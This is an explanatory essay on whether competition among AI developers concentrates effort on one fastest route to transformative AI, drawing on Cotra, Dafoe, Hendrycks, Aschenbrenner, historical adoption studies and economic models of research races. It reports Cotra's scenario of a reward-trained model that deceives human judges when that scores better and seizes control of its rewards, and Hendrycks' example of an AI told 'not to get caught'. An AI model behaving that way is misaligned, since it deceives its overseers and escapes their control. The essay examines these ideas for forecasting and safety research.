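# Whether competitive pressure selects a single fastest route to transformative AI

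## What the claim says and why forecasters care about it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined the term this way for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He described three kinds of system that would probably qualify, none of which needs a humanlike mind. The first could do all the work of human scientists in developing an epoch-making technology. The second could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages. The third is a weapons or surveillance system powerful enough to drive a change of that scale itself.

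Companies and states compete to build transformative AI, and some forecasters conclude that a developer that takes a slow route will lose to one that takes a quicker route. On this view, the world will get the quickest route, so anyone who wants to know when transformative AI will arrive, or what it will be like, can study only that route.

In this argument, a route is a way of building transformative AI. Competitive pressure is the loss of profit, power or even survival that a firm or state expects if a rival builds the technology first. That expectation is enough to change behaviour. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes developers who value safety but still believe that going slower would put them at a strategic disadvantage. The best-funded route is now the large language model, which The Straits Times' *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (2026) describes as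 the technology behind the vast majority of AI investment. Developers first train such a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which gives it broad knowledge and skill. They then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, people or automatic checks score the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Forecasters disagree about how much a slower rival loses. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, compares AI with the stealth bomber. When the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies had slightly worse planes, whereas they had no equivalent when it built nuclear weapons. Alexander thinks a two-year gap in AI usually leaves the slower side with somewhat weaker AI, except in a very sudden takeoff, when a six-month lead could bring fusion power and nanotechnology overnight.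 If he is right, the pressure to take the fastest route is mild in most scenarios but overwhelming in a few.

The harsher picture is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes and rejects this picture, arguing in part that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. The pace also varies from month to month. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the leading companies in August 2026 to racing drivers under a yellow flag, though the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. These accounts concern speed, and two rivals can both go as fast as possible along different routes, so pressure to hurry does not by itself show that everyone will take the same route.

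### Three claims that are easy to confuse

One version of the argument is trivial because it amounts to the tautology that whichever route arrives first arrives first. This would be true even if that route got there by luck, so it doesn't help a forecaster predict which route it will be.

The concentration claim is that competition draws nearly all effort to one route to transformative AI before anyone has built it. A forecaster can check whether this is true by looking at where the money, chips and researchers go.

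The efficiency claim adds that this one route is the fastest available. This is much harder to check, because nobody can observe how long the neglected routes would have taken with the same money and people.

Suppose five companies can choose between routes A and B. Route A already yields products that sell, and every company expects it to reach transformative AI in about ten years. Route B has no products. With full funding it would take six years, but nobody knows this, and estimates run from four years to never. A company that bets on B gives up revenue for years and may end with nothing, so all five choose A, and one of them succeeds in year ten. Competition concentrated all the effort on the slower route, but an observer in year eleven might still conclude that the fastest route had won.

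François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize for progress in AI reasoning, holds this kind of view about the real world. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeated Chollet's older remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, by five to ten years. His complaint is that the industry focused too much on language models. The Straits Times notes that those models have since done better than their early critics expected. Good results on the chosen route cannot prove that a neglected one was slower, but they do reduce the possible delay, because the sooner language models lead to transformative AI, the less time any alternative could have saved.

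The boldest recent statement of the general argument is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. It compares humanity to a stream that follows the path of least resistance into a valley. It argues that there is "often only one efficient method" of solving the problems a society faces, and supports this with cases of independent invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France worked out the same way of smelting aluminium without knowing of each other. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish had separate histories for more than 10,000 years, yet both ended up with irrigation, currency, standing armies and cities on a grid.

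The aluminium case is the best of these examples because Hall and Héroult found the same process. It supports convergence, but they could have converged on the method that was easiest to find given the chemistry of 1886, with a better one a few steps further off. The cases therefore bear on the concentration claim but do little to support or weaken the efficiency claim.

Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, disputes even the claim that societies converge on the same technologies. Drago's *Technocalvinism* points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, and that the Incas domesticated llamas but loaded cargo onto their backs instead of hitching them to carts. Drago concludes that either societies have some choice about what they develop or the best technology for a problem sometimes goes uninvented. Drago also thinks that Barnett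 and colleagues have made their position impossible to refute, since they can dismiss any technology that failed to appear as one that offered no decisive advantage. That criticism has force, because a claim compatible with every possible history is no stronger than the trivial one.

### How finely to divide the routes

The answer also depends on what counts as one route. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that there were many possible paths to transformative AI, not all of which involved copying most functions of the brain. Routes can be defined broadly as whole fields, such as machine learning, in which systems learn from data, and brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a brain and simulate it on a computer. Under that definition, machine learning looks like the single winner. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), today's general-purpose models are all based on deep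 learning, which trains networks of simple connected units by adjusting the strength of the connections.

One level down, developers' choices are still fairly uniform. Most of the leading models use the transformer, an architecture with a mechanism for picking out the most relevant parts of its input. At the next level, developers who share an architecture can differ a good deal in their choice of data, tasks, source of rewards and the amount of computing power a model may use while it works out an answer. Some well-known researchers also want to change what models learn from. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* that Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun have founded companies to build world models, systems that learn how an environment changes and how it responds to an agent's actions. These companies are part of the consensus if a forecaster defines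 the route as "deep learning", but depart from it if the forecaster defines the route as "language models".

The historical evidence shows the same pattern. Barnett and colleagues observe that several civilisations invented writing separately but wrote on different materials: clay in Mesopotamia, papyrus in Egypt, bamboo in China and bark paper in Mesoamerica. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has a theory that economic and military competition drives such convergence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that scholars who study a technology decision by decision tend to find accidents, dead ends and rival visions of what a bicycle or an aeroplane should be, while scholars who study centuries at a time tend to find regular trends that nobody seems to control. He thinks both groups can be right at their own scale, much as wind explains the ripples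 on the sea and the Moon explains the tides.

A forecaster can therefore make the concentration claim true by defining routes broadly enough, or false by defining them narrowly enough. "Transformative AI will run on digital computers" is a safe prediction but nearly useless. The level that matters depends on the question. Convergence looks strongest at the level of fields, but many of the differences that matter for safety, such as who or what assigns rewards in training, are at the level of recipes.

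### Cotra's "easiest path"

In the July 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, examined one training method and described a scenario in which it ends badly. Cotra called the method human feedback on diverse tasks. In the scenario, a company called Magma trains a single large neural network, Alex, to do research at a computer as a remote employee would. Alex first learns to predict text, video and other data, and then to imitate what a person would do in a given situation. Magma then uses reinforcement learning to train Alex on tasks as varied as maths puzzles, strategy games, programming and business advice. The rewards come from human judgements, or from automatic measures such as a game score when the human judges are content to rely on them.

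Cotra thought this was the most straightforward route because it needed so little invention. Developers had already used each of the techniques to train some leading models. A team with a suitable network, enough computing power and the money to hire many people to write and grade tasks could have started immediately. "Easiest" in the essay therefore means closest to existing practice, which is not necessarily quickest. A route that needs no new ideas may need so much computing power that a cleverer method gets there first.

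Cotra also did not treat the route as the only one. She warns in the essay that it may not work, and lists alternatives in a footnote: chaining together many small specialised models, relying wholly on automatic rewards, or programming the system by hand. These differ from the main route at different levels of detail. Programming by hand would abandon machine learning, whereas relying on automatic rewards would change one part of the training method.

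Competition enters through Cotra's "racing forward" assumption, that AI companies try to train the most powerful models they can and do not pause before those models could defeat humanity. Cotra adopted this assumption to simplify the discussion and explicitly did not claim it was true. But Cotra doubted that companies would stop just before their models became dangerous. Cotra expected that if enormously powerful AI is possible, someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, would try to build it, and everyone else would feel "at least some pressure to beat them to it."

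Racing forward is about how hard companies push, and it does not explain why they would all take this particular route. For that, the essay relies on a separate assumption, that the method keeps working as models get larger and tasks get harder. Cotra came closer to an argument about selection in the essay's *Appendices*, published on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes. One passage discusses debate and amplification, techniques that break a large claim into pieces small enough for people to check. If these turned out to need more computing power or data than plain human feedback, Cotra wrote, developers could come under a lot of pressure to cut corners and do something more like the plain version. Cotra also denied that an AI takeover is inevitable, and expected that if humanity avoids one, it will be because people grew worried enough to switch to a strategy designed to prevent it. This position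 is weaker than the concentration claim because it allows for a collective decision to move developers off the easy route that competition pushes them towards.

The essay is more than four years old. Today's leading systems still learn first by prediction and then by reinforcement learning, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that their recent gains have come increasingly from training after the prediction stage and from using more computing power when they run, rather than from larger models alone. Cotra had expected reality to be messier than the story, with more division of labour between models and no clear line between training a system and using it.

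### What hangs on the answer

Forecasters can use the claim most directly to estimate timing. Two years before the essay, Cotra had based a forecast on one route. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, the 2020 forecast projected when a project could afford the computation needed to train a single transformative model. Cotra estimated how much computation 2020 methods would require from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, allowed for cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. The choice of route did not depend on its being the quickest. Training one giant model is an unusually brute-force approach, so its date could serve as a "soft upper bound" on the date of transformative AI by any means.

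Some arithmetic shows why other routes can only bring the date forward. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the chances that each route succeeds by a given year. If the routes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one has succeeded is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

If three independent routes each have a 30 percent chance of reaching transformative AI by a given date, the chance that at least one does is about 66 percent. A forecaster who follows only one route would report 30. Real routes share chips, researchers and ideas, so their chances are correlated and the true figure would be below 66. If the concentration claim is right, the neglected routes have almost no chance and the single-route forecast is good enough. This holds even if the efficiency claim is wrong, because a route that nobody funds doesn't affect the date, however fast it would have been.

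A forecaster can choose the right route and still get the date wrong. In a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander judged that Cotra's assumptions had mostly held up where contemporaries challenged them, but that the headline date was about twenty years too late.

The stakes are higher for safety research. Cotra's argument for expecting a takeover depends on the details of the recipe. A capable model that earns reward by pleasing human judges has a reason to look well behaved whenever they are watching, and to deceive them where deception scores better. Once it can seize control of its own rewards, it no longer has that reason to behave well. A different recipe might not create the same incentive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) asserts more broadly that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. If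 so, and if competition does select the fastest recipe, safer alternatives will go unused unless they are nearly as fast, and researchers would do better to fix the recipe that is going to win. If several recipes remain competitive, fixes that work for only one of them may go unused.

The efficiency claim matters most to people who hope to steer AI development. If the industry has found the fastest route, every alternative means a delay that somebody must be willing to accept, but if it hasn't, some safer alternative might cause no delay. Dafoe is cautious about steering for a more practical reason, which is that it requires someone to see two viable routes and foresee where each leads. Knowing one viable next step in technology is enough to build a good business on, so people who know two before the rest of the market must be rare.

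Barnett and colleagues think barriers can delay a technology with large advantages but never stop it. Jan Kulveit objects that this leaves out the chance that humanity becomes better coordinated and starts to choose its path. Drago offers renewable energy as a counterexample, since governments and investors supported it through years of losses until it could compete with fossil fuels on cost. This example also fits Barnett and colleagues' own account of nuclear power, which they say societies could restrict because coal, gas and other substitutes work about as well for nearly the same price. Both sides can accept that societies have a choice where good substitutes exist. But Barnett and colleagues believe nothing will match AI systems that replace human workers entirely, while Drago believes systems built to assist people could stay competitive for a long time if someone invests in them early.

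## How competition selects among technologies

Dafoe's theory of military-economic adaptationism, which he worked on as an academic in the early 2010s, tries to explain how a society can lose its choice of technology even though nobody orders it to change. The theory concerns machines together with the institutions, skills and habits people need to use them.

Dafoe's theory is a specific case of a more general idea about selection. Groups do things differently, and some practices spread further than others because the people who follow them gain money, land or imitators. Nobody has to intend the result. Under the general idea, many kinds of pressure can do the selecting, so a technology could spread because it suits a religion or makes the people in charge look good. In Dafoe's theory, rivalry for wealth and security does the selecting.

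The theory has three conditions. New technology must make new arrangements possible, as railways did when they let governments move armies across a country in days. Some of those arrangements must give the groups that adopt them an economic or military advantage. And competition must be intense and last a long time, because where it is weak, a group can ignore the advantage and survive.

If the conditions hold, advantageous arrangements spread further than others, and societies become better adapted to economic and military competition, whether or not their members become happier. These conditions produce a long-run trend only if competition keeps rewarding the same trait, and even strong trends have reversals. According to *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, societies have grown more complex more often than simpler, but many shrank because they never developed the institutions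 to control a larger area or cope with new conditions.

Historians who dislike determinism often say that a technology merely opens a door. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he accepts this, but thinks military and economic competition then forces people through the door. When one group gains by adopting a technology, its rivals must adopt it too or gradually lose resources to that group. His example is Britain's electricity supply, which began with small local power stations. The historian Thomas Hughes thought these suited the country's tradition of local democracy. Britain moved to a national grid when keeping them became too expensive.

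Selection is slow if it works only by eliminating the losers. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* cites estimates that about 10 percent of clans among New Guinea's small-scale farmers died out every 25 years. At that rate, half of them would die out in roughly 165 years.

People can shorten the process by looking ahead, testing ideas in models or small trials that stand in for the real competition. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection, a term he takes from a historian of aviation. For example, aircraft designers test model wings in a wind tunnel and keep the shapes that behave as they want, instead of building aeroplanes to see which ones crash. Similarly, a government that expects to lose a war can reform its army beforehand. This method is much faster than waiting for failures, but its results are only as reliable as the model.

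### Japan's temporary refusal

To test the theory, Dafoe looked for a society that had rejected a militarily useful technology, and found one in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly two and a half centuries. Japan had firearms at the start of their rule. In Dafoe's account, the shoguns gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the craft. The policy accompanied a feudal order with the samurai at the top.

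In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy came to open Japan to trade, bringing steamships that could move against the wind without sails. He demonstrated his cannon and promised to return in a year with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval led to the Meiji Restoration, after which Japan sent people abroad to learn everything they could about Western industry. By the Second World War, Japan could fight the United States and Britain for control of Asia.

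Japan's case shows that a society could refuse a technology for a long time but not forever, since its freedom to do so lasted only until Western powers chose to end it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, adds that Japan had so long because it was an island, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have feared invasion much sooner. Dafoe acknowledges that few cases are this clear, because most societies feel the pressure early and adjust before anyone threatens them with force.

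However, the case doesn't show whether the inventors of steamships and modern guns took the quickest route to them. Those technologies already existed by 1853, so the Japanese could see that they worked and copy them with the help of books and teachers, whereas the developers of the first transformative AI will have no working example to copy.

### What the long-run data show

Two large studies test for effects of competition across many societies. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tracked how twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, spread through nearly 170 countries from 1820 to 2008. They asked whether countries adopt new technologies faster when they have more reason to fear one another.

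They argue that this fear depends on how evenly countries share the world's power. If a few countries hold most of it, disputes are rarer and the others gain less by trying to catch up. To measure this, Milner and Solstad used a standard index of concentration:

√[(Σπᵢ² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]

In this formula, *n* is the number of countries and πᵢ is country *i*'s share of the world's power resources, averaged over total population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. The index is 0 if all countries have equal shares and 1 if one country holds all the resources.

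Their mathematical model explains why a government would respond. Firms that profit from the old technology oppose the new one and consumers favour it, but everyone suffers if the country loses a dispute with a rival. The government ends up choosing the level of support *s* for the new technology that maximises

3*V*(*s*, τ) + *F*(*s*) + *C*(*s*).

*F* and *C* are what firms and consumers gain or lose from the technology itself. *V* is the expected outcome of foreign disputes, and it counts three times because the government, firms and consumers each care about it. τ is the chance of a dispute divided by the spread of strength between countries. When τ rises, security counts for more relative to the firms' objections, and support for the technology goes up.

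The data fit this prediction. On average, use of a technology per person grew by 4.26 percent a year. When concentration was one standard deviation lower, at 0.24 instead of 0.28, the expected growth rate was about 5.6 percent, nearly a third faster. When Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are not much help against a foreign threat, the relationship became about 20 percent stronger. Changes in concentration helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse.

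The main analysis has more than 80,000 observations, but its effective sample is smaller. All countries share one concentration figure in any given year, so there are fewer than 200 separate values, and each is similar to the one before. The pattern still holds when Milner and Solstad reduce the data to one observation per year, but much else changed over those two centuries and could help explain it.

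Their case study of Sweden shows the pressure at work in one decision. For more than 25 years, the Swedish parliament debated and rejected state funding for railways, although their military uses were known. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, parliament agreed to large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s, railways took almost 15 percent of government revenue.

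All of this concerns adoption, and most countries adopt machines that somebody else invented. Milner and Solstad also checked whether the twenty inventions came faster in competitive periods and found no link, though twenty inventions are too few to settle the question. Their evidence for competitive pressure is therefore about the spread of existing technologies, while the efficiency claim is about the search for a new one.

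In the second study, *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) recorded which military technologies 373 societies used over almost 10,000 years, from the late Stone Age to the Industrial Revolution. They combined 46 yes-or-no indicators, covering metals, weapons, armour, animals and fortifications, into a score for each of 35 areas in each century. They then tested which facts about one century predicted the score in the next.

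An area's own previous score mattered most. Scores also rose faster when the world's population was larger, in areas close to the Silk Routes across Eurasia, in societies that had iron and cavalry, and in societies whose languages were related to those of well-armed peoples. The result for population supports an older theory in which technology *T* grows according to

d*T*/d*t* = *kNT*,

where *N* is the world's population and *k* is a constant. More people means more potential inventors, and more existing technology gives them more to build on, so doubling either one doubles the rate of progress.

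Once the analysis allowed for these other factors, the size and organisation of individual states had no detectable effect on how quickly they gained weapons. This fits Dafoe's theory, because it suggests that a state's weapons depended more on its surroundings than on its own qualities. But Turchin and colleagues had no direct measure of rivalry. The Silk Routes carried traders as well as armies, so weapons could have spread along them without much threat. The study also cannot distinguish societies that adopted a neighbour's weapons from those that a neighbour conquered, and Turchin and colleagues warn that their method cannot prove causes. Independent checks are scarce. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical and theoretical work on history, counts eight quantitative studies of social complexity, of which six use the same databank.

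One detail in the study doesn't fit the idea that competition selects a single winner. Societies within reach of mounted archers had good reason to take up riding themselves, but the same threat also led to better armour, crossbows and fortifications.

### The objection from close-up history

Social constructivists are the historians and sociologists who study technology decision by decision. They were reacting to earlier writers such as Lewis Mumford, who described "the Machine" as a force that drives society, and Jacques Ellul, who thought the demands of efficiency coerced people's choices. The constructivists looked at the records and found people making choices, but no such force.

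Some constructivists also object on moral grounds that if experts talk about AGI as inevitable, citizens lose the chance to imagine it differently, and the people building it can avoid responsibility by saying they have no choice. Dafoe answers that reformers need to know what they can change, or they will waste their effort on changes that the rest of the system cancels out.

Dafoe's main reply is that military competition is easier to see over long periods, which is the point of his comparison with ripples and tides. Wars are rare in the career of any one engineer or minister, so a historian who studies a few years closely will seldom see military competition at work. Over centuries it is everywhere. Most of its effect comes through anticipation, which Dafoe admits makes his theory hard to test. A minister who fears falling behind looks much like one who believes in national greatness,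 so a critic can always attribute the minister's decisions to that belief. The Swedish case supports Dafoe because politicians already knew what railways could do for an army, and the threat had changed.

Wiblin raised the harder case of Britain, arguing that a country with nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours surely doesn't choose its housing policy for fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, but he thinks national security warnings still influence governments.

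The reply about scale works well for the spread of guns or railways over centuries, but it is much weaker for the first transformative AI, which a handful of companies may build within a few years. Dafoe accepts that individual decisions and accidents matter at that smaller scale.

### The first arrival happens only once

Competition can turn a small advantage into dominance, but it also needs many rounds to do so. Suppose that 1 percent of an industry's output comes from firms with a better method, and that the method lets them grow 10 percent more than their rivals in each round of competition. Their share is only about 1.1 percent after one round, and it takes about 48 rounds to reach half.

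Transformative AI arrives for the first time only once. If every developer has taken a slow route, no faster rival can beat them, so competition cannot correct the mistake.

As a defender of the efficiency claim could point out, there are many rounds of competition before the last one, because AI companies keep releasing models and winning or losing customers. This gives companies a strong reason to copy each other's successes, but each round rewards whatever makes a good product at the time. Under Dafoe's condition for a trend, competition has to keep rewarding the same trait, so competition for customers leads to transformative AI by the quickest route only if the best product at every stage happens to lie on that route. A method that earns nothing until it is nearly finished, like route B in the earlier example of five companies, never gets through the first round.

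The argument for the efficiency claim therefore depends on foresight. Developers would need to use vicarious selection to compare routes that nobody has finished. They can use small training runs and standard tests somewhat as aircraft designers use wind tunnels. But aircraft designers know what a wing has to do and how the forces on a small wing relate to those on a large one. AI developers are less sure what transformative AI requires, and a method that does badly in a small trial might do well in a large one. Money and expertise also gather around whichever method worked first, which makes a fair comparison harder.

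Dafoe (2025) warns people who want to steer technology that even one viable next step is hard to know. This applies equally to companies that only want to go fast, and a company that is unsure of the next step can hardly rank whole routes made up of many steps. Economists' models of research races assume this kind of uncertainty, and in them rivals do not always choose the same approach.

Developers can still converge on the same method without much foresight. Dafoe points out that researchers had the basic insights about gradient descent, the error-reducing procedure behind deep learning, long before it had much impact. The method seems to have needed cheap computing power. Once any doctoral student could afford to experiment, somebody was likely to discover how useful it was. This makes the timing of a breakthrough fairly predictable and explains why several groups might reach the same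 method at about the same time. It also suggests that methods that make good use of cheap computing will win, although, as with aluminium smelting, winning does not make them the quickest.

### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that once many AI systems exist, they will meet the three conditions the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. The systems will vary, because users want different things from them. New versions will resemble old ones, because developers copy and modify what they have. And some designs will spread more than others, because companies with weaker designs will copy stronger ones. A human generation takes decades, but Hendrycks thinks AI systems could eventually go through several generations in minutes, which would give selection many rounds in which to act.

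He expects this process to favour selfish systems, those that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options and will sometimes do better for its owner, so other companies have a reason to copy it.

Hendrycks sees the same pressure in the history of AI, where in his view developers gave up some control at each step in return for performance. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess in the 2010s by playing against itself, could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but its decisions were much harder to follow. Large language models then picked up abilities that their developers had neither planned nor wanted.

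That history is the part of his argument most relevant to routes. It supports the idea that competition moved the field from hand-written rules to deep learning, but it can't show that deep learning was the quickest option. His main argument does not depend on the route. He thinks people can work out which traits selection will favour without knowing how future AI will work, just as they could predict eclipses before anyone fully understood gravity. So he could be right about selfish systems even if the first transformative AI came by a slow route.

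The argument is weaker where customers and governments consider safety when choosing technologies. Hendrycks grants that companies have some commercial reasons to make AI safer, but thinks the demand for performance has outweighed them. He also accepts that global coordination could stop the process, though it would have to be unprecedented.

### Whether the first to arrive wins everything

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a single round of competition could settle the outcome. In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, he argues that the first country to build superintelligence, AI much smarter than the smartest people, will have a decisive military advantage because billions of automated scientists and engineers could do decades of weapons development in a few years.

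Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive a technological lead can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the US-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. He thinks a few months might be enough if AI starts to improve itself very quickly.

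If Aschenbrenner is right, the competitive pressure to arrive first is about as strong as it could be, but it doesn't help a government find out which route is shortest. It could make governments more conservative, because they might lose the war by gambling on an unproven route. Aschenbrenner expected China to compete partly by stealing the key algorithms from American companies, whose security he considered very poor. A country that catches up by theft ends up on the leader's route, whether or not it is the fastest. A decisive victory would also end the contest, so no rival could later prove that another route was better.

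Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a large lead because a country that is two years ahead, rather than two months, can spend some of that time on safety. He doubts a treaty would hold, since each side would gain so much by breaking it.

The history of electricity gives reason to doubt that the winner would gain so much so soon. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) treats both electricity and AI as general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and need other inventions to reach their potential. The first industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing until the 1920s. Swapping a factory's steam engine for an electric motor saved little energy. The big gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to take advantage of the change.

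Armed forces were no quicker. Even the first navies to use radio and electric gun-firing did not use them widely until just before the First World War. Radar, which grew out of a discovery made in 1888, became important in the Second World War. Submarines, which had far fewer uses, spread much faster. The US Navy introduced the first modern one in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets by 1913.

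Experts also predicted the effects of electricity poorly, which is a problem for anyone who relies on vicarious selection. Many expected rays that could destroy whole armies. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices, saw the importance of electricity earlier than almost anyone in his profession, but in 1904 he wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever."

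Being first with one application was not enough either. Russia was the first to jam enemy radio in battle, also in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to build on this. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. If AI follows this pattern, a few months' lead will matter much less than Aschenbrenner thinks, and a country that picked a slower route will have years to notice and switch.

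In Aschenbrenner's picture of superintelligence, billions of automated engineers could perhaps redesign factories, which electricity could not do, and might invent the missing technologies as well. He admits that frictions could slow them down but expects the advantage to be decisive anyway. Some of the delay in adopting electrical technology, though, had little to do with engineering. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. It took the First World War, several acts of Congress and a series of presidential orders to make them accept it.

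## How rivals divide effort when the fastest route is unknown

A developer with no rivals can still have good reason to fund several routes, because it doesn't know which is fastest. Economists call this parallel development. In the 1950s the RAND Corporation was studying how the US Air Force should run its research, and Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, built a mathematical model of parallel development. He advised, and argued further in a 1961 article, that the Air Force should run competing projects during the early, cheaper stages of a programme. The case was strongest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, when nobody could say which alternative was best, and when a prototype cost little compared with the whole system.

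A simple example gives an idea of the benefit. Suppose that each route will take 4, 8 or 12 years with equal chance, and that the luck of one route has no bearing on the others. A developer with one route waits 8 years on average. With two routes there are nine equally likely combinations. In five of them at least one route takes 4 years, in three the quicker route takes 8, and in the last both take 12. The average wait is therefore

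(5 × 4 + 3 × 8 + 1 × 12) / 9 = 6.2 years.

With three routes, the wait is 5.3 years. The second route saves 1.8 years, the third saves 0.9, and a fourth would save about 0.5, so each added route helps less. Adding routes saves no time if the same hidden obstacle slows them all.

Developing several routes in parallel can save money if the developer learns early which is quickest. Suppose each route costs $1 billion a year. Running one route until it succeeds costs $8 billion on average, and running three until one succeeds costs $16 billion. If the developer learns after a year which of the three is quickest and drops the other two, the average falls to $7.3 billion. Starting with three routes is cheaper than running one as long as the ranking becomes clear within about 16 months. The saving depends on ranking the routes correctly, since a misleading early test could lead the developer to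 drop the best one.

Nelson's kind of developer can hire a second team without weakening the first. If money, chips or researchers are limited, the second team has to take them from the first, and the answer depends on how quickly extra effort stops helping. Let *x* be the share of effort that goes to the better route, and suppose that the chance of success per year is 0.10√*x* on that route and 0.06√(1 − *x*) on the other. The square roots mean that a team with a quarter of the resources still makes half as much progress. The developer should move effort to the second route until a little more would help both equally, which happens when

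0.10/√*x* = 0.06/√(1 − *x*), so *x* = 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.06²) ≈ 0.74.

With this 74/26 split, the two rates add up to about 0.117 a year, so the expected wait is 8.6 years, compared with 10 years if all the effort went to the better route. Moving a quarter of the effort to the other route slows the better one by only about 14 percent and brings the other to half its full speed.

The answer reverses without the square roots. If progress is proportional to effort, moving any effort to the second route loses more than it gains, and the same 74/26 split would lengthen the wait to about 11 years. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, make the same point about research in general: when returns to effort are constant or rising, one line of research is always best on average, and a planner should put everything into it. So a concentrated industry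 could be sensible. In AI, one very large training run may need most of a company's chips, which favours concentration, but a hundredth researcher on the same method probably adds less than the first researcher on a new one, which favours spreading effort.

### What a rival changes

Suppose two firms each have enough resources for one route. Route A works with probability 0.6. Route B works with probability *q*, whether or not A works. If both firms choose A, they are testing the same idea, so they succeed or fail together. A firm that succeeds alone wins a prize worth 1, and if both succeed, they split it.

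If both choose A, each can expect 0.6 × ½ = 0.30. A firm that leaves for B wins the whole prize if B works and A fails, and half of it if both work, so it can expect

0.4*q* + 0.6*q*/2 = 0.7*q*.

Leaving is worthwhile only if 0.7*q* is more than 0.30, which means that *q* must be above about 0.43.

Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 1, which they split equally if both succeed. Route A has a 60 percent chance of working, and route B independently has a 35 percent chance. If both firms choose A, they succeed or fail together, so each expects 0.30. A firm that switched to B would expect only 0.245, so both stay on A, and the chance that anyone succeeds is 0.60. If they split up, that chance would be 1 − (0.4 × 0.65) = 0.74. A single owner of both firms would send one to B however small its chance, because a second team on A adds nothing in this example. Competing firms don't do this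 because the firm that switched would lose 0.055, while the other would gain 0.195 by sharing the prize less often.

This fits the concentration claim, but only over part of the range. When B's chance is between 0.43 and 0.6, the firms take different routes even though everyone agrees that A is the better bet. More competitors also make the neglected route more attractive, because the share of the prize for those on A gets smaller. With *n* firms on A, one of them gains by leaving if *q* is greater than

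0.6 / (0.4*n* + 0.6).

That figure is 0.23 for five firms and 0.13 for ten. In this simple model, a crowded race is harder to keep on one route than a race between two firms.

In the example, two teams on the same route always succeed or fail together. This is an exaggeration, since one team may spot something the other missed. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* accepts that some duplication is justified for this reason, but finds that competing firms can still duplicate too much.

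### What economists have proved about rivalry and direction

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, proved a more general version of this result. In their model, two firms choose projects from a line that runs from 0 to 1. The closer together their choices, the more likely the projects are to do well or badly together. Projects near the ends of the line are more unusual and cost more. If the results are worth *x*₁ and *x*₂, society only benefits from the better one, so its expected gain is

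E[max(*x*₁, *x*₂)] − the costs of both projects.

Firm 1 receives *x*₁, the full value of its invention to society, but only if *x*₁ is greater than *x*₂. Dasgupta and Maskin assumed that the winner receives the full value so that any remaining distortion would have to come from the race itself. The firms also know the odds of every project and don't mind risk.

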